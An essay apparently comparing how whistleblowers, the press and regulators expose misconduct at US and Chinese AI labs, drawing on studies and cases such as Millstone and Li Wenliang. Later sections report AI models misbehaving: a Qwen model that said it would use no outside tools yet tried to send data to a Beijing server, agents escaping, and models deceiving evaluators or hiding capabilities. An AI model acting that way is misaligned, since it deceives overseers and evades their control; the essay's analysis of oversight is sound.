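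Press scrutiny has its own measurable effect on corporate misconduct. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) found that after a daily newspaper closed, violations at local plants, shops and offices of listed companies rose by 1.1 per cent and penalties by 15.2 per cent. The study covered 33 closures and 26,450 violations of federal rules on matters such as workplace safety, pollution and fraud. Local decline could have caused both the closures and the violations, but the result held in a separate test of closures that followed the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took newspapers' classified advertising. The effect was concentrated in counties with only one newspaper and among the better-known companies. In an interview quoted by Talking Biz News, Heese said that without press coverage a company can pay a fine and keep its reputation.

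These figures cover only violations that an agency detected, so if newspapers also help agencies find violations, the true increase was larger. Heese and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research on the press was mixed. One study found that critical coverage in the British and American press led Russian companies to improve how they were run. Another found that American companies did not change executives' pay in response to press coverage.

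### A warning at a nuclear plant

In the 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, took a warning to an industry regulator that had inspectors on site. In 1992 he had realised that when workers refuelled one of the reactors at the company's Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, they routinely moved all its hot fuel into a storage pool at once. The plant's safety analysis assumed they would normally move about a third. If the cooling system had failed, the pool could have overheated.

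Galatis pressed his managers for more than a year and then went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's reactors. NRC staff had known about the practice for years and allowed it. He filed a formal petition in August 1995. In January 1996 the NRC put Millstone on its list of plants that needed the closest attention, and in March Time magazine put Galatis on its cover. By the end of that month all three Millstone reactors were out of service, and the company needed the NRC's approval to restart them. Two stayed shut for more than two years, and the oldest never ran again. The NRC later fined the company $2.1 million.

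Inspection alone did not stop the practice because the NRC's staff had grown used to it. Galatis's petition and the publicity around it made that tolerance embarrassing. Time's cover story does not explain all of the NRC's response, since the agency had acted two months earlier, but neither Galatis nor Time could have kept a reactor shut on their own. Dyck and colleagues, who include Galatis in their sample, record that his co-workers shunned him, that the company probably paid him to leave, and that he said he would not speak up again.

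### What carries over to AI labs

Insiders' main advantage is that they come across problems in the course of their work, while outsiders have to look for them. This advantage does not depend on rules or regulators, and it should be at least as strong at an AI lab. The shares that Dyck and colleagues found do not carry over, because auditors, analysts, short sellers, the SEC and industry regulators together exposed nearly 60 per cent of the frauds in that study. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is third-party evaluators, whose access the labs control. Employees and reporters will probably account for most of what comes out about the labs, but this will not mean that they catch more, since problems that an inspector would have found may stay hidden.

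Whistleblowers at AI labs also face the personal losses seen in other industries, but not the rewards, because a dangerous test that breaks no law produces no fine or overpayment they could share. Leder-Luis could calculate savings because Medicare records what it paid for each treatment, but nobody has a comparable figure for an accident that better monitoring prevented.

The evidence that companies behave better afterwards applies only partly to AI labs. Wilde attributes the improvement at the companies he studied to their expecting a regulator to examine them. A lab has the same reason to be careful about what it tells investors, what it promises in a government contract, and whether it follows the safety framework it must publish under SB 53. Outside those areas, that fear of enforcement is missing. Nine months after the GPT-4o story, OpenAI had still not kept its promise of more testing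 time, according to its testers. This is a single case, but it contrasts with the two-year improvement at Wilde's companies.

Leaks can work without a law protecting employees if somebody has reason to fear the consequences. *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2017) found that after the first leak of customer data from a tax-haven bank, depositors withdrew money from tax havens. Banks known to help with tax evasion also lost market value, while banks with no such ties did not. Depositors presumably feared their own tax authorities, whereas an AI lab's customers face no such risk if the lab cuts its testing short.

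The newspaper study partly applies to the labs, because a company's reputation can suffer even if it breaks no rule. But the labs are among the most closely watched companies in the world, so losing one newspaper would matter much less to them than to a factory in a one-newspaper county. They would gain more secrecy if their employees stopped talking to reporters. The earlier research had mixed results. American companies kept paying executives highly despite the coverage, and that pay was legal, as most of the labs' testing decisions were. The Russian companies operated under weak domestic rules but changed under pressure from abroad. OpenAI's commitments to Canadian ministers after the Tumbler Ridge story fit the Russian pattern better.

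California could copy OSHA's press releases without a new law. Heese and Leonelli's results suggest that the attorney general's yearly summary of SB 53 reports would come too rarely to encourage many tips, and would achieve little without press coverage. Announcing each enforcement action and naming the hotline would probably bring in more reports. The reduction in injuries is less likely to follow, because OSHA could send inspectors after a tip, while California has no inspectors for AI labs.

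Countable harm matters less than the other two conditions, as Millstone shows. Nobody there had been hurt, but the NRC could act because the plant had departed from the terms on which it was allowed to operate. SB 53 sets weaker terms for AI labs, because a lab can rewrite the safety framework it has to follow, whereas Northeast Utilities needed the NRC's consent to change its licence. California's attorney general can sue a lab that breaks its framework, but the lab does not need his permission to resume testing.

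## The same channels in China

Chinese regulators can order a developer to stop offering a model, which California's attorney general cannot do without going to court. Chinese AI companies are therefore generally subject to more government power than American ones, although Washington has also used export controls to suspend a model. Public warnings from employees, reporters and campaigners generally put very little pressure on Chinese companies, because the state controls those channels too. Reports to officials can put more pressure on them, since the government invites such reports and sometimes pays for them.

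### Who may publish a warning

A Chinese news organisation needs a state licence, and its reporters need official press cards. Since 2017, websites and social media accounts have also needed a permit to publish news on politics, the economy or other public affairs. The Communist Party's propaganda departments tell editors which subjects to avoid, and a 2014 rule bars reporters from publishing critical articles without their employer's approval.

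Researchers at Sun Yat-sen University counted 175 investigative journalists in China in 2017, 58 per cent fewer than in 2011. Causes included censorship and the collapse of newspaper advertising. Foreign bureaus fill little of the gap. China expelled correspondents of three American newspapers in 2020, and Chinese citizens may work for foreign media only as assistants.

Some investigative reporting survives in China. In July 2024 The Beijing News revealed that tanker trucks had carried cooking oil after fuel without being cleaned between loads, and the central government opened an investigation that month. Business reporters also find sources inside AI companies. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* cites an anonymous AI researcher who told the Chinese outlet LatePost how hard it had become to get an interview at a lab. But no Chinese outlet appears to have published anything like the stories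 about OpenAI's rushed testing.

A source for such a story would risk prison. China's state secrets law covers science and technology, and officials can classify information after someone has disclosed it. Passing state secrets to foreigners can bring life imprisonment. A 2024 revision of the law added "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do some harm if leaked. A regulator's assessment of a model might well count as a work secret.

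Defamation can be a crime too. Under a 2013 court interpretation, a fabricated online claim is serious enough to prosecute once it reaches 5,000 views or 500 reposts. Companies can also go to the police about claims that damage their products' reputation. In January 2018, officers from Inner Mongolia travelled to Guangzhou to arrest Tan Qindong, a doctor who had written online that a medicinal liquor made in their region was "poison". They held him for about three months and released him after a public outcry.

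### Acting together, or leaving

The American open letters of 2024 and 2026 would be hard to organise in China. Every union must belong to the party-led All-China Federation of Trade Unions. When workers at Jasic Technology, a Shenzhen maker of welding equipment, tried to organise their own branch in 2018, the company dismissed several of them, and police detained workers and students who supported them. Associations generally need official approval to register, so groups like Encode or the AI Whistleblower Initiative probably could not campaign against a Chinese lab for long. Few lawyers would take a politically sensitive case after the police rounded up about 300 rights lawyers and activists in 2015.

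Leaving the country has also become harder. In May 2026 Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* added that researchers were being asked to hand their passports to their employers. Academics and managers of state companies have faced such rules for years, but according to Fortune (2026) their extension to private AI firms was new. By late September the curbs also covered spouses and children of certain executives, according to Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*.

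All these reports go back to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who did not say how many people the rules affect. The rules appear meant to keep technology in the country, not to silence critics. But they still close off the safest way for a Chinese researcher to speak, which is to move abroad first, and the restrictions on relatives give the state leverage over those who stay behind. The reports are also evidence that some information gets out, since people with knowledge of a sensitive policy on AI staff described it to foreign reporters twice in four months.

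### Reports that the state wants

Chinese workers can report dangers to officials through hotlines such as 12350 for workplace safety and 12315 for consumer products. Under national rules from 2018, a person who reports a serious workplace hazard can receive 15 per cent of the resulting fine, up to 300,000 yuan (about $42,000). Since 2021 the market regulator has offered up to 1 million yuan for reports of major violations, including dangerous food, medicines and industrial products. These schemes do not clearly cover the training or testing of AI models, and no US agency pays for reports of dangerous AI.

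In September 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, told government departments to set up systems for internal whistleblowers, with generous rewards and strict protection. The guidance covers people who report "major risks" as well as serious violations. On paper this resembles the American bill, which would protect people who report dangers that break no law. But an employee can't enforce guidance to departments in court, and one whose warning embarrassed officials would depend on those same officials for protection.

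In China, who receives a disclosure matters as much as what it contains. In November 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that runs on a vast number of servers, and told the American foundation that maintains it. Security researchers everywhere normally tell the maintainer first. The following month China's industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

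### Li Wenliang

Li Wenliang was an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital. On 30 December 2019 he told former classmates in a private chat group that seven people linked to a local market had an illness like SARS, and asked them to warn their families. Screenshots of the chat spread, and on 3 January police made him sign a letter saying he had made false statements and "severely disturbed social order". The State Council had promised strict protection for whistleblowers less than four months earlier. Li went back to work, caught the new coronavirus and died on 7 February.

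Public anger was too widespread for censors to contain. The national anti-corruption agency sent investigators, who concluded in March that the police letter was improper. The Wuhan police withdrew it and apologised to his family, and in April the government named him a martyr.

The correction did not extend beyond Li's case. In March censors deleted an interview in which Ai Fen, the head of emergency medicine at Li's hospital, described how her superiors had reprimanded her for sharing the test result that led to his warning. That December a court sentenced Zhang Zhan, who had posted videos from Wuhan, to four years in prison. The state could honour Li because it could blame local police for his treatment.

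Li's case is an imperfect guide to AI, because he had not reported anything to the authorities and Wuhan's health commission announced a cluster of pneumonia cases the day after his message. But the police punished him for a warning that reached the public before officials had decided what to say, and an engineer who posted that a lab's AI agents had escaped would be in a similar position.

### Two protests on GitHub

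Chinese programmers have twice used GitHub, an American code-sharing site, to say things that domestic platforms might have removed. China briefly blocked the site in 2013 but restored access after programmers complained. Blocking it permanently would hurt the country's software industry.

The first protest began in March 2019 with a page called 996.ICU. The name refers to working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week and ending up in intensive care. More than 200,000 users endorsed the page within weeks, and contributors listed companies that imposed the schedule. Several Chinese companies' browsers blocked the page. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, called such hours a blessing, while state media criticised forced overtime. In 2021 the Supreme People's Court and the labour ministry declared the schedule illegal, though the practice continues. The two-year delay makes it hard to credit the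 protest alone, but the protest shows that Chinese technology workers can organise in public when the party can adopt their complaint.

The second case, in July 2025, came from inside an AI laboratory. It followed an anonymous analysis of Pangu Pro MoE, a model whose files Huawei had released. According to zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the business site TMTPost, the analysis reported a correlation of 0.927 between internal patterns of that model and of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and pointed to a leftover Qwen copyright notice in the code. On 5 July Huawei denied copying, saying it had trained the model itself and followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei’s AI Lab Fends Off Accusations It Copied Rival Models* (2025) called such a rebuttal unusual for the company.

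The next day someone who claimed to work on the Pangu team published *盘古之殇* (roughly, "Pangu's Sorrow") on GitHub. The author alleged that another group in the laboratory had repeatedly taken competitors' models, trained them further and presented them as Huawei's own. The author wrote that colleagues had wanted to report this through the company's conduct office, but managers stopped them because the good results also benefited people higher up. The author produced no internal records, fearing that information-security staff would trace them, and admitted that part of the account came from colleagues. For a time the author posted regular updates to show that they were safe, and wrote that Huawei seemed to be compiling lists of suspects.

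Nobody has independently confirmed the insider's account. Its many details about teams, model sizes and working conditions suggest real inside knowledge, but do not prove fraud. Huawei's denial responded to the earlier analysis and came a day before the insider's claims appeared. The post was about honesty and credit rather than safety, but the case is close to the American pattern because someone reportedly tried an internal channel, found it blocked and went public, and Chinese media covered the dispute. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported both the analysis and the denial.

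Staff may also speak openly on subjects the state does not mind. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote on his blog that he felt forced to join a "cruel arms race", because rivals would replace his work with AI even if he slowed down. Jacob Coxon described the same pressure when he left Anthropic. But Liu directed his anger at Anthropic and OpenAI, and broke off a passage about communism with the words "I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise". According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), his post stayed online and state-owned media covered it sympathetically.

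### What does constrain Chinese developers

Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has generally had to pass a security assessment and register the service. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The technical standard for the assessment lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". A company must test its model on questions from a bank of at least 2,000 and get acceptable answers at least 90 per cent of the time. The US has no federal equivalent of this check before release, though the check mostly covers what a chatbot tells its users rather than whether an agent can break out of a test.

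Officials can also give direct orders. Business Standard reported that they made Meta unwind its $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the internet regulator was examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. The party has committees inside large private companies, and in 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, with the right to name one of its three directors. A Chinese lab that ignored a minister's safety concern would take a much greater risk than OpenAI took with the senators' letters.

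It is unclear how often ministers have such concerns. China's latest AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, lists models that seize resources without permission, deceive evaluators or hide what they can do. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that the framework imposes no duties that depend on a model's capabilities, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

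SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine of those had results out by the launch. It did not count general statements that a company had tested a model. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis also did not apply a main model's results to its smaller versions. The 3.6 per cent figure therefore makes disclosure look rarer than it would if each family of models counted once. Companies may also run tests without publishing the results, and DeepSeek says it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks. A more telling finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together.

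State-linked testers hold some of the missing information. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in 2025 and rated nine as medium risk. It published most results without naming the model, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, tested models for power-seeking and hostility to humans, but later updates were narrower (ChinAI's *Abandoned?*). A poor result may embarrass a developer in front of officials, but if the model isn't named, the developer's customers, rivals and junior staff don't find out.

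Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no clear channel for employees at Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek either, and described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity". But in October 2026 ByteDance's research unit set up an alignment and preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers for it, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). The recruitment came amid growing scrutiny of AI agents in China and the US, so American disclosures may have helped prompt it.

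### Open models and closed companies

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, several leading Chinese developers release the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of their strongest models. Anyone with enough computing power can then run and examine these models without the company's permission.

In October 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a line of text to a server in Beijing during a security test, after writing in its reasoning that it would use no outside tools. Critics objected that Cohere, a potential rival, had steered the model towards this behaviour, and Cohere published the raw records after developers asked for more evidence (The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*). Other companies soon reproduced the result. According to Colville, they thought a training accident was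 more likely than a deliberate back door, though none could rule out a back door, and the upload occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. The discovery did not require a leak, and Alibaba could not have stopped the tests.

Tests of released models cannot show how a lab trained a model, what its managers knew or how its unreleased systems behave. They could not have revealed the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal tests. Publication also does not make a dangerous model safe. Moonshot released Kimi-K3.1 Pro on 5 November although the company Artificial Analysis had found that it had the strongest hacking abilities of any open model. In those tests, the model never refused a question on safety grounds. Once Moonshot had released the weights, it could not withdraw them, even though the danger was publicly known.

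| | Leading US labs | Leading Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | Mostly closed; outsiders test them through the company's service | Often open; outsiders can run and inspect them |
| Safety results for major models | Often published | Rarely published |
| Managers' decisions | Leaks, resignations, lawsuits and some official inquiries | Almost nothing, apart from rare posts such as the one about Pangu |
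| Whistleblowing policy | Published by OpenAI, and in part by Anthropic | No clear channel found at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek |
| Who can stop a product | The company, a court, or the federal government through export controls | The company, or officials who need not explain why |

### Is American openness a reason to want America ahead?

Dario Amodei and many officials in Washington want democracies to stay ahead in AI. Zhang summarises their reasoning this way: AI could multiply national power and democracy is the better system, so export controls against China are justified. She found that a well-informed Chinese contact could hardly believe this was the whole argument.

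A related argument is that the leading developer will probably meet new dangers first, so the world should prefer that it be American. If a lab's employees can speak and reporters can publish, the public learns of a mistake sooner and can press the company to correct it, and these channels work better in the US.

The premise about channels is sound, but the argument is weaker in assuming that exposure leads to correction. Openness only makes a leading lab safer if it changes what the lab does, and being American is not enough to ensure that. OpenAI's executives put a launch date ahead of two employees' warnings, and the company kept cutting its testing time after reporters exposed the problem. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. It also accused Meta of enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, and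 gave xAI the same failing grade as DeepSeek.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a small chance of correction is better than none. Their best evidence is OpenAI's pauses in 2026, though an accident did more to cause them than any leak. Hugging Face could announce the attack because nobody required it to ask the government first. A Chinese victim would have had to report a serious incident to the authorities, who could then decide what to tell the public. But Chinese officials might have ordered the tests to stop, whereas in the US that decision stayed with OpenAI. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department did order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model, according to the Future of Life Institute. But those orders concerned finished models, not tests inside a lab.

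The accident argument gives some reason to prefer an American lead, but a weaker one than its supporters suggest. It also does not justify a faster race, because a lab that stays ahead by cutting tests loses the time in which anyone could act on a warning. If the government came to treat the leading labs as military assets, secrecy rules could close some of the channels the argument depends on.

### What would settle it

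Better evidence would compare similar problems in both countries. SemiAnalysis's count of published tests had no American equivalent, so a simple start would be to apply the same method to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Researchers could report comparable faults in released models to Chinese and American developers and record how long each took to fix them. They could also ask former employees of Chinese labs who now live abroad, in confidential interviews, whether anyone had delayed a release for safety reasons and who had insisted on it. The most valuable record would be a list of the models that Chinese regulators refused or sent back, with the reasons, but only the state could supply it.

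Until then, the absence of alarming news from Chinese labs is very weak evidence about their safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab has a 50 per cent chance of a serious internal accident in a given year, and that the public would learn of 60 per cent of such accidents in the US but 5 per cent in China. After a year without news, the probability that an accident had happened would fall to about 29 per cent for the American lab but only to about 49 per cent for the Chinese one. The silence is not evidence of a hidden disaster either, since a safe lab would also produce no such news. Because accidents at American labs are more likely to become public, the long list of known ones does not show that these labs are more dangerous than Chinese labs.
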